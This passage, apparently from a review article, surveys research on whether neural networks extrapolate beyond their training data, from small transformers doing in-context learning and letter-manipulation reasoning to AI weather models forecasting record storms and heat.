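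The first method interpolates in the hull sense, because its estimate is always a weighted average of training tasks. It therefore can't return a value above 3, whatever the examples are, but ridge regression can.

With 64 training tasks or fewer, the transformer behaved like the first method, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks by training on more prompts without adding tasks. Below the threshold, the extra prompts made the model more like the first method and worse on new tasks, while above it they made the model more like ridge regression and better on new tasks.

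The threshold was lower for a smaller network, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, perhaps because a small network has less room to memorize. The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, to about 2¹⁵ tasks for 16 coefficients and 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of training tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks densely would grow exponentially with the number of coefficients.

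With 32 coefficients and 2²⁰ training tasks (about a million), the transformer was still close to ridge regression, while the first method did much worse than it had with fewer coefficients. The convex hull of a million points drawn from a bell curve in 32 dimensions contains almost no new points drawn from the same curve, so nearly all the new tasks the transformer solved were outside the convex hull of its training tasks.

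This result qualifies what Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded about inductive bias. The first method would have achieved a lower training error than the general solution the transformer found, so the training objective alone does not explain why the transformer found it. Something in the network or the training procedure must have favored the general solution.

### Tasks from only part of the space

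The new tasks in that experiment came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. They used linear functions with ten coefficients and scaled each list of coefficients to length 1, which places every task on the surface of a sphere. They drew all training tasks from a cap around one pole and varied the cap's half-angle, the angle from the pole to the edge, from 15° to 180°, where the cap covers the whole sphere.

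Models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upward, they did almost equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. Adding noise to the outputs moved the transition to about 135°. Changing the number of layers or coefficients did not noticeably change the 120° figure. Similar transitions appeared at about 135° in a classification task, and at about 60° or 135° in small nonlinear functions, depending on how the researchers drew the functions' parameters.

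Models needed both a wide angle and a large number of training tasks to solve tasks across the whole sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Some models only memorized their training tasks, others also solved new tasks within the cap, and the rest solved tasks across the whole sphere.

The training data covered more of the sphere than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap includes about 94 percent of the surface, and a 135° cap includes more than 99 percent. The models were therefore filling in a small missing region. But the test tasks near the opposite pole were still far from the training data, at least 55° from any training task in the 120° cap. In three dimensions, the 120° cap covers only 75 percent of the surface, and the transition still came at about the same angle.

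When the prompt contained few examples, models trained on narrow caps were more accurate inside those caps than the general solution, least squares, because they could use what the training tasks had in common.

Goddard and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Yadlowsky and colleagues because the two studies tested different shifts. Goddard and colleagues used only linear test functions, whereas Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the kind of function. Goddard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to every training task.

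Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They studied linear functions whose training tasks come from several flat subspaces, and asked what happens in the span of those subspaces, meaning everything reachable by adding and scaling their members. For a simplified one-layer transformer and very long prompts, they proved that the error on any task in the span falls to the level of the noise, even in regions where the training program produces no tasks at all. For tasks tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the error is

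error = q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of dimensions of the span. With q = 10 and a tilt of 30°, the error exceeds the noise by 2.5. This is the average squared size of the part of the task that lies outside the span, and the model misses exactly that part. A small transformer of the same design as the language model GPT-2 behaved in the same way.

The models handled points outside the hull but inside the flat space of the data, and failed outside that space. This is essentially the boundary Ord draws between extrapolation and hyperpolation. Marcus's network also failed in a direction along which its training data never varied.

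However, models can fail even inside the span. The 15° cap spans all ten dimensions, yet models trained on it failed on most of the sphere. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) also cites evidence that transformers trained on least-squares problems go wrong when the distribution of prompts shifts, whereas a true least-squares procedure would not. According to the paper, it is unsettled why in-context learning works even for these simple functions.

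### Reasoning in an artificial alphabet

LLMs often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning extends beyond the training data. They trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each problem gives a string and two operations to apply in order, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

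Applying F1 and then F2 to APPL gives the intermediate string NCCY and the answer CCYN. A model trained on this composition solved it for every test string. Another model was trained on three compositions (F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice) and tested on the fourth, F1 twice. For APPL, the intermediate string is again NCCY, and a second F1 restores APPL. The model wrote NCCY correctly but almost never reached the right answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, it copied the most similar pattern from its training, F1 then F2, which would give CCYN.

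The table shows how often the intermediate string and the answer were right. F3, which the researchers added in a further experiment, reverses the string.

| Compositions in training | Composition in the test | Intermediate string | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F3, F3 F2, F2 F2 | F3 F3 | 100% | 9.19% |
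| F2 F3 | F3 F2 | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, the reasoning is wrong but the answers are right. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model that always applies F1 first writes NCCY instead of PPLA as the intermediate step but still ends with CCYN. The order of F2 and F3 does matter, and the answers there were wrong too. Neither a plausible chain of reasoning nor a correct answer therefore proves that the model followed the steps it was given.

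As in Marcus's experiment, two rules fit the training data equally well. In the three training compositions, the operation after F1 was always F2, so "after F1, move the first letter to the end" worked as well as "apply whichever operation comes next". Three compositions is also very few, since Raventós and colleagues needed more than 16,000 tasks to get a general solution for linear functions. The two kinds of task are too different to compare directly, but the models of Zhao and colleagues may have trained on too few compositions to pass a similar threshold.

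Zhao and colleagues also report zero accuracy when one or both operations in the test were absent from training. This is weak evidence about generalization, because a model trained only on F1 cannot infer what F2 stands for, and neither could a person. Accuracy was also zero in a test with letters absent from training, but that result is weak evidence for a similar reason. A model trained from scratch isn't given the order of the alphabet, so it cannot infer which letter is 13 places after an unfamiliar one.

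A small amount of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, fixed the models' failures on new operations. The models quickly learned an unseen composition when the fine-tuning data included examples of it at a ratio of just 0.015 percent. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as an extension of the training distribution. The result also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed for the task, since so few examples could hardly have taught them all of it.

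### Longer and shorter problems

Models trained only on four-letter strings got every four-letter problem right and none with two, three, five or six letters. They tended to add or remove letters until the string was four letters long. Models also did poorly on problems with a different number of operations than in training.

When every training string has four letters, the rules "write four letters" and "write as many letters as the input has" fit the data equally well. Zhao and colleagues found that the model did better on new lengths when they prepared the training text in a way that exposed it to more varied lengths. Filling the unused space with blanks did not help.

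Length generalization, the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training, also depends on inductive bias. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues, who got transformers to do arithmetic on longer numbers by building the structure of the task into how the network represents positions. Shared weights had a similar effect in Mitchell and Bowers's copying network. A theory by Zhou and colleagues predicts that a transformer will generalize to longer inputs only if the rule that works at every length is simpler for it to represent than a shortcut tied to particular positions.

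Zhao and colleagues also changed the format of the problems by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols at random. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered symbols rose, and insertions lowered it the most. Part of the drop is the length effect again, since deleting a letter from APPL leaves a three-letter string. Changes to the letters and operations mattered much more than changes to the surrounding text. For natural text, *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* proposes inserting synonyms at random positions, both in training and in use, as a remedy. It reports better predictions for text outside the training support.

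Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem, which says that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a small sampling term

B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The theorem only sets an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't imply that the error grows with Δ. When the training data contains none of the test problems, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, although no error can exceed B. The bound is therefore uninformative in the cases where the models failed, and it would also hold for a model that generalized perfectly.

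### Programs with unfamiliar structures

Operations on letters give a model few ways to be partly right. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, used a larger space of tasks in which they could measure distances. They listed all arithmetic programs with one input x and up to six operations, such as addition, division, sine and square root. After they removed invalid programs and duplicates, about 7 million remained. The model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced them. Any program with the right outputs counted as correct.

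The researchers described each program by its behavior (the shape of its graph) and its structure (how its operations fit together). In the first experiment, they trained models on a million programs chosen to cover behaviors evenly, to cover structures evenly, or to vary in both. The table shows how often the models' first attempts were correct on test programs chosen in each way.

| Training programs | Tests varied in both | Tests spread over behaviors | Tests spread over structures |
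|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over behaviors | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Spread over structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Varied in both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The three training sets were the same size, but only the one that varied in both respects gave stable results. Specializing in behavior produced the best single score and the largest losses elsewhere, similar to the result with Goddard and colleagues' narrow caps.

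In the second experiment, Voigt and colleagues found the median of all the programs, trained on the 80 percent nearest to it, and tested on the outer 20 percent. They call this a test outside the training support, although they defined the boundary by distance from the median. When they measured distance by the programs' behavior, accuracy was 13.1 percent both inside and outside the boundary. When they measured it by structure, accuracy fell from 18.8 percent inside to 13.0 percent outside, a relative loss of about 30 percent.

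The models could produce unfamiliar behavior from familiar structures but had more trouble when the programs were built in unfamiliar ways. The outer programs may also be inherently harder. The experiment did not include a model trained on outer programs, which would have shown how much of the trouble was due to that difficulty.

Larger networks did better on every test, but the gains were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same number of percentage points. CLIP's accuracy rises in a similar way with the number of examples of a concept. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened with scale. Voigt and colleagues see the slow gains as a fundamental limit on how well transformers find new solutions. But accuracy also rose log-linearly on programs inside the boundary, so slow improvement is not specific to extrapolation. The researchers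 also enlarged the network without adding training programs, so their results don't show how more data would have affected accuracy.

In the nearness sense of interpolation, distance from the training data helped predict failure in only some tests. When test programs were chosen differently from the training programs, those a model solved were on average closer to a training program than those it failed. With the varied training set and matching tests, every test program had a close neighbor in the training data, but the model still failed about 80 percent of the test programs at the first attempt. The programs it solved were hardly any closer than the rest.

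### Whether small models resemble large ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that a small transformer trained from scratch on one artificial task may have little in common with an LLM. Developers pretrain LLMs on an enormous variety of tasks, then often use reinforcement learning to train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Yadlowsky and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a family of functions, or a weighted average of two, would correspond to in language. They also tried to train a version of their model that received numbers as discrete symbols, as a language model receives text, but could not get it to learn.

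One reply is that Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and all of them failed in the same way outside their training data. Larger models learned faster from fine-tuning, but only on the kinds of problem it included. This addresses the objection about size but not about data, because the larger models trained on the same narrow data as the small ones. Raventós and colleagues found that whether a model generalizes depends on the variety of tasks it trains on, and that a larger network may need more variety.

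Zhao and colleagues also tested two pretrained LLMs, LLaMA3-8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-14B-Instruct (14 billion), after fine-tuning both on problems from the artificial alphabet. The table shows how often the whole response, including the intermediate string, was correct.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Same compositions as in fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| New composition of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
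| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| Familiar composition, 5% of symbols altered | 32.3% | 10.0% |

This is the most direct evidence that the failures are not limited to tiny networks. Pretraining on a large share of the web did not give either model a general procedure for the new compositions. However, fine-tuning on a few fixed patterns can make a model rigid, as additional training on ImageNet did to CLIP. Before the fine-tuning, both models gave random answers. Zhao and colleagues take this to confirm that the problems were new to the models, but anyone who hasn't learned what F1 and F2 mean would also have to guess. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

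Voigt and colleagues tested no large models, but they suggest that LLMs score above 90 percent on coding benchmarks because internet-scale training data contains something close to almost every benchmark problem. On this view, what looks like reasoning is often interpolation. They did not measure how close the benchmark problems are to the training data, and they say nobody can while that data is secret. Their own models also wrote each program directly, without the intermediate reasoning that current systems use, which they name as a limitation.

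Raventós and colleagues are more optimistic about language. They argue that if a moderate number of tasks is enough for linear functions, LLMs may be able to solve many language tasks that differ considerably from their training text. They add that nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them, or can therefore tell whether an LLM has trained on enough tasks to pass such a threshold. Experiments with artificial data could at least show whether reasoning also has a threshold, but Zhao and colleagues never used more than three operations, although they varied the size of their models almost 50,000-fold.

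## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Unlike small models trained on artificial data, AI weather models forecast real weather, often better than the leading physics-based models. Developers train them on decades of global weather records rather than web data, so researchers still know exactly what the training data contains and can look up its strongest storm or remove it. Physics-based models provide a comparison because their equations also hold for storms stronger than any on record.

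### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It combines a physics-based model with observations that correct the model as it runs. FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from NVIDIA, describes the atmosphere by 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, at about a million points roughly 28 km apart. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state six hours later:

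state in six hours = M(current state, weights)

Training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the records. To forecast five days ahead, the network runs 20 times, each time taking its last output as the new input.

The years from 1979 to 2015 contain about 54,000 six-hourly states, each with some 20 million numbers, so practically every new state, calm or stormy, lies outside the convex hull of the old ones. Weather researchers instead ask whether an event is stronger than anything in the records. They call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example.

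### Training without the strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by deleting storms from FourCastNet's training data. Tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) fall into five categories by wind speed. As a storm strengthens, the pressure at its center drops below the normal value of about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). ERA5 underestimates the strength of cyclones, so the researchers based their thresholds on ERA5's own pressure values, with Category 3 starting at about 988 hPa and Category 5 at 970 hPa.

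They made five training sets from the 1979–2015 data and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
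|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All times with a tropical storm below 988 hPa (25%) | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only for the Western Pacific | Every storm there strengthens, many to well below 970 hPa |
| The same, but only for the North Atlantic | Every storm there strengthens, many to well below 970 hPa |

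Hurricane Lee's pressure in ERA5 fell to 960 hPa in 2023, according to a later account by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. Nearly all forecasts by the networks trained on complete or randomly reduced data fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong storms predicted a much weaker hurricane. They forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and their predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, at least 20 hPa above the ERA5 minimum.

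The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms had some success on the first day, but then the strengthening they predicted slowed sharply. When it started a day after, with the storm already beyond the training range, they predicted weakening. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. Other kinds of networks also flatten or drift outside their training range, depending on how they represent their inputs.

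These networks forecast global weather, cyclone paths, and Category 1 and 2 storms about as well as the others, so standard accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

The random deletion shows that the amount of data was not responsible. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks had failed to learn a basic physical relation. Above the layer of air near the ground, the forces in a cyclone nearly balance:

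inward pressure force = V²/r + fV

V is the speed of the wind around the center, r is the distance from the center, and f depends on the latitude. Within about 200 km of the center, forecasts by the networks trained on complete data violated this balance about as much as forecasts by the networks trained without strong storms. The networks trained on complete data still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so violating the balance is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure.

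The deletion covered only the tropics, so all the training sets still contained many storms from the middle latitudes with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses in rising air. The link between low pressure and strong wind is also much weaker in the middle latitudes.

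Whether coverage predicts these results therefore depends on which storms count as comparable. Counting strong tropical cyclones in any basin gives the best prediction, but it requires knowing which storms work in the same way. Counting low pressure anywhere on Earth would wrongly predict success for the networks without strong tropical storms. If only storms in the same ocean basin counted, the networks in the last two rows would be expected to fail as badly as those networks, but the ones without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as those with complete data on 3 of the 13 test storms there, and worse on the rest.

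FourCastNet is an older model, which the researchers chose partly because it takes little compute to train. The gap they tested was also large: the strongest storms left in the training data were Category 2, and the test storms were Category 5. A network might still predict storms correctly when they are only slightly stronger than those in its training data.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The most in any 12 hours from 1979 to 2020 was 33 mm. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS nevertheless both predicted a peak of over 50 mm. This looks like successful extrapolation, but Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways in which a model could have made the forecast:

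- Extrapolation means forecasting an event stronger than any in the local records by learning from weaker local events.
- Translocation means forecasting it by learning from events of similar or greater strength in other regions, provided that they work in the same way.

The Dubai storm was a type of low-pressure system common in the middle latitudes, and the training data contained many such storms elsewhere with at least as much rain. Sun and colleagues call an event like this a regional gray swan. A global gray swan exceeds every similar event in the training data, anywhere in the world. Category 5 storms were global gray swans for the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones.

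To test for translocation, in which a model learns from similar storms in other places, researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on data that capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours for similar storms outside the Dubai area. They left the Dubai data unchanged, so a model that relied on local events should have made the same forecast as before, but the predicted peak fell to just over 30 mm. The model still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

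The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns elsewhere to Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because Sun and colleagues replaced the heavy rain in the training data with false values instead of removing it. In the altered data, even the strongest storms of this type brought no more than 30 mm of rain. A model that could extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones would also have learned this false limit. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out some extrapolation.

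GraphCast uses the same weights in every region, which may help it transfer what it learns in one region to another, as shared weights helped Mitchell and Bowers's copying network. If similar storms from different regions have similar embeddings, then translocation would be interpolation between embeddings. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility but call it speculation.

Training data that includes a similar storm with heavier rainfall does not guarantee a good forecast. The researchers selected the five heaviest rainfalls from comparable storms between 2020 and 2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

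Weather models can underestimate extreme storms because such storms are rare and because of how developers train the models. Suppose that 90 mm of rain will fall on one of three neighboring squares, each equally likely, and none on the other two. A forecast that puts all the rain on one square has a two-thirds chance of being wrong, with a 90 mm error on that square and another on the square where the rain falls. Its expected total squared error is 2/3 × (90² + 90²) = 10,800. Predicting 30 mm for every square gives 60² + 30² + 30² = 5,400. A model trained to minimize squared error therefore learns to predict 30 mm everywhere, although no square ever gets that amount.

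A third model, FuXi, shows how much this blurring matters. It predicted a peak of about 25 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. Both forecasts came from the same training data, so the rarity of such storms can't explain the difference. FuXi's developers had optimized it for accuracy over long periods, and Sun and colleagues think this made it smooth out small features. More examples of heavy rain would not remove an error that comes from uncertainty about where the rain will fall.

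### Record heat, cold and wind

Single storms can be unusual in many ways. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using every heat, cold and wind record set on land outside the Antarctic in 2018 and 2020. A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than every value in the 1979–2017 data for that grid point and calendar month. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave could produce many heat records at neighboring points.

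Zhang and colleagues considered defining extrapolation by the convex hull but judged that the hull would take too much computation. Their criterion is stricter, since a point outside the range of even one variable is always outside the hull.

Over the whole of 2020, three AI models (GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather) were generally more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, though Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and their temperature forecasts were too low for heat records and too high for cold records.

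Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts. If the old record is 35°C and a model never predicts more than that, its forecast will be at least 1 degree too low when the temperature reaches 36°C and at least 5 degrees too low when it reaches 40°C. HRES had a much smaller tendency to underestimate heat and wind records, and its errors on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

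A temperature that sets a record for one place and month is usually ordinary for another place or month, so in most cases the models had trained on hotter days somewhere. If the errors did come from a cap, translocation evidently did not make up for the lack of local examples.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. The AI models in the comparison minimize squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which can be extreme. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of 34°C and a 10 percent chance of 40°C. The average is 34.6°C, so if the temperature reaches 40°C, the forecast is 5.4 degrees too low. If the hot outcome is 44°C instead, the average is 35°C and the error is 9 degrees. The underestimate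 grows with the margin of the record, even though the model has the exact probabilities and no cap on the temperatures it can predict.

Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases in which both forecasts exceeded the old record. HRES was still more accurate, though there were far fewer such cases. Averaging does not easily explain that result, because a good average should remain accurate when the forecast is extreme.

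Wessel and colleagues compared two Google DeepMind AI models, GenCast and the newer FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based model on the heat of 2022. All three produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 11 to 21 percent for GenCast and 9 to 17 percent for FGN. FGN also scored 24 percent better than the physics-based ensemble at predicting three days ahead whether a record would occur.

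A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to between 9 and 16 percent, about the same as FGN's. Much of the ensemble's disadvantage on that measure therefore came from forecasts that were too similar to each other. Both AI models still had better overall scores for extreme heat than the corrected ensemble.

This is strong evidence against the claim that AI weather models generally can't forecast record heat. But the study covers only one year and no cold or wind records. It also uses the same 1979–2017 baseline for records, so a model with more recent training data may have trained on some of the higher values from after 2017. The result also doesn't refute the FourCastNet experiment, which compared networks that differed only in their training data.

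### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

A cyclone forecast can be wrong about the storm's path or its strength, and a single score may not show which. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare even when the cyclone is. This may be why FourCastNet could predict the paths of Category 5 storms without any strong storms in its training data.

In *Can AI forecast the extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared FGN and GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on cyclones from 2025. For each storm, they measured the probability each ensemble gave to the place where the storm actually went. They scored 41 of 53 storms, leaving out the 12 that appeared in too few forecasts. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90 percent of those 41 storms, and GenCast did better on 78 percent.

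Both AI models still underestimated peak winds, mainly early in the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference. Their errors were mostly in strength, and they came close to reproducing how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

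Another possible reason for the models' weak winds, besides a failure to extrapolate, is that ERA5, their original training data, underestimates storm winds. Developers had fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's more detailed operational data, but the strength of their storms stayed closer to ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training data may still influence the models, though they did not test this.

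More accurate measurements of the same storms might correct that error, but more of the same data would not. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a version of FGN that also trains on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes of global weather data.

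The model produces extra maps alongside its ordinary forecast. One gives the probability that a cyclone's center is at each point on the grid, and others give properties such as the maximum wind. A prediction of maximum wind counts toward the training loss only within 120 km of a real cyclone's center, where the database supplies the correct value. The model can therefore predict a wind stronger than any on its coarse weather map.

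On storms from 2023 and 2024, its average forecasts of maximum wind were more accurate than those of HAFS, a detailed physics-based model that the US weather agency designed for hurricanes. Three days ahead, the advantage was 3.75 knots, about as much as physics-based forecasts had improved in ten years. Five days ahead, its average error in the storm's location was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It was also better at predicting rapid intensification, an increase in wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. It scored 0.5 on these predictions, while the leading operational models scored just below 0.3. The score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total number of correct warnings, false alarms and misses.

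These results show that the predicted winds were too weak in large part because of poor measurements in the training data. The coarse weather maps contained enough information to estimate a storm's strength, but the model needed accurate examples to learn how. Alet and colleagues also found that training on the cyclone database improved long-range forecasts of a storm's location by the equivalent of about six hours.

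Alet and colleagues did not test extrapolation. For each test year, they retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, and that data included strong cyclones. They write that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. That is fair for extremes with accurate examples in the training data, but a storm stronger than all of those examples would be a different test.

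### Simulated storms as training data

Archives contain no measurements of storms that have never happened, so giving rare events more weight in training doesn't help. Sun et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data.

One method is ensemble boosting, which starts from an extreme event in a climate simulation. Researchers go back to a point a few days or weeks before the peak, change the humidity by amounts as small as a rounding error, and run the simulation again. The new runs soon diverge, and some become more extreme than the original. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses an existing set of 3,600 simulated heatwaves around Paris made this way, from three original heatwaves with 12 starting days each and 100 runs per starting day.

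In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) search for extreme storms by adjusting the starting weather in NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. They adjust it step by step to produce a stronger storm at a chosen place, with a penalty that keeps the changes small. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north toward Canada in 2022, and turned it into a storm that struck the US East Coast as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's 940. None of 1,000 runs with random changes of similar size came close to this storm.

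A network trained on such simulated storms could forecast similar ones by interpolation, because the physical equations in the simulation would already have done most of the extrapolation. Its forecasts would depend on the quality of the simulation. Zhang and colleagues cite the FourCastNet experiment as a sign that adding extremes to the training data works, but the storms that improved the forecasts in that experiment were real rather than simulated.

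Sun and colleagues were more skeptical of using generative AI to generate the missing storms, since no such model had yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that a generative model can do this in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They trained a model called StormGen on rainfall over southeast Texas after removing the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first hours of a removed storm, StormGen generated 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, 34 percent of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak intensity. This share did not systematically fall for more severe storms.

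However, the researchers instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to forecast one from the preceding weather. They also defined the boundary by duration and intensity together, so some of the storms they removed from the training data may have been new combinations of durations and intensities that remained in it.

Simulated storms also need the right internal structure. Hakim and Agrawal found their storms using a model with grid points about 300 km apart, too far to represent a hurricane's core, and they call this a major weakness. FourCastNet learned nothing useful about tropical cyclones from midlatitude storms with equally low pressure, so a simulated hurricane with a realistic pressure but an unrealistic core might not help either.

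## Scientific models that depend on how inputs are represented

When researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, the remaining records were consistent both with an atmosphere in which tropical cyclones can keep strengthening and with one in which they never get beyond Category 2. The network's inductive bias therefore determined which one it learned. This problem is called underdetermination, because many functions agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Scientists can influence which function a model learns by choosing the numbers that describe each input. That choice can move inputs into the convex hull of the training data, and it sometimes determines whether a model works outside its training range.

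### Functions that agree on the training data

Chance alone can lead a network to learn very different functions. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained the same network 1,000 times on noisy samples of a cosine wave added to a sloping line, with different random starting weights each time. The training inputs were between 20 and 40, and every run fitted the training data well. But on inputs from 0 to 50, the error ranged from about 29 to 185 and averaged 67. Reporting only the best run would make the network look much better at extrapolation than it usually is.

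Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare the sine of x with a polynomial that closely imitates it:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

Noise makes it harder to tell such functions apart. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of σ and that the two functions typically differ by ε within the training range. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method using n measurements from that range can guarantee a probability of picking the right function above

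Φ( √n × ε / 2σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is 0.0016. If σ is 0.1, the limit is 53 percent for 100 measurements, hardly better than a coin toss, and 79 percent for 10,000. With a million measurements it is practically 100 percent. Enough data from the same range can therefore separate these two functions. But no amount can separate functions that are identical there, such as one that is 0 everywhere and one that is 0 up to π and then rises.

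Data from beyond the training range can help identify the right model. Aguilar and colleagues fitted four candidate models to a sine wave between −π and 0, one built from sines and cosines and three from powers of x. Cross-validation, which scores models on withheld parts of the same range, selected the right candidate in 81 percent of 300 trials. Scoring the models on data from 0 to π, a range as wide as the training range, selected it every time. But when the additional data covered a strip only 0.04 wide, the selection was right at most 72 percent of the time, less often than with cross-validation.

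### How networks continue beyond their data

An earlier study worked out what one common type of network does in the region that the data leave open. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Three such units are enough to imitate the square of x on a short range:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 × max(0, x − 1) + 2 × max(0, x − 2)

This function equals x² exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each unit adds one bend, and after the last bend, at 2, the function is a straight line. At x = 10 it gives 44 instead of 100.

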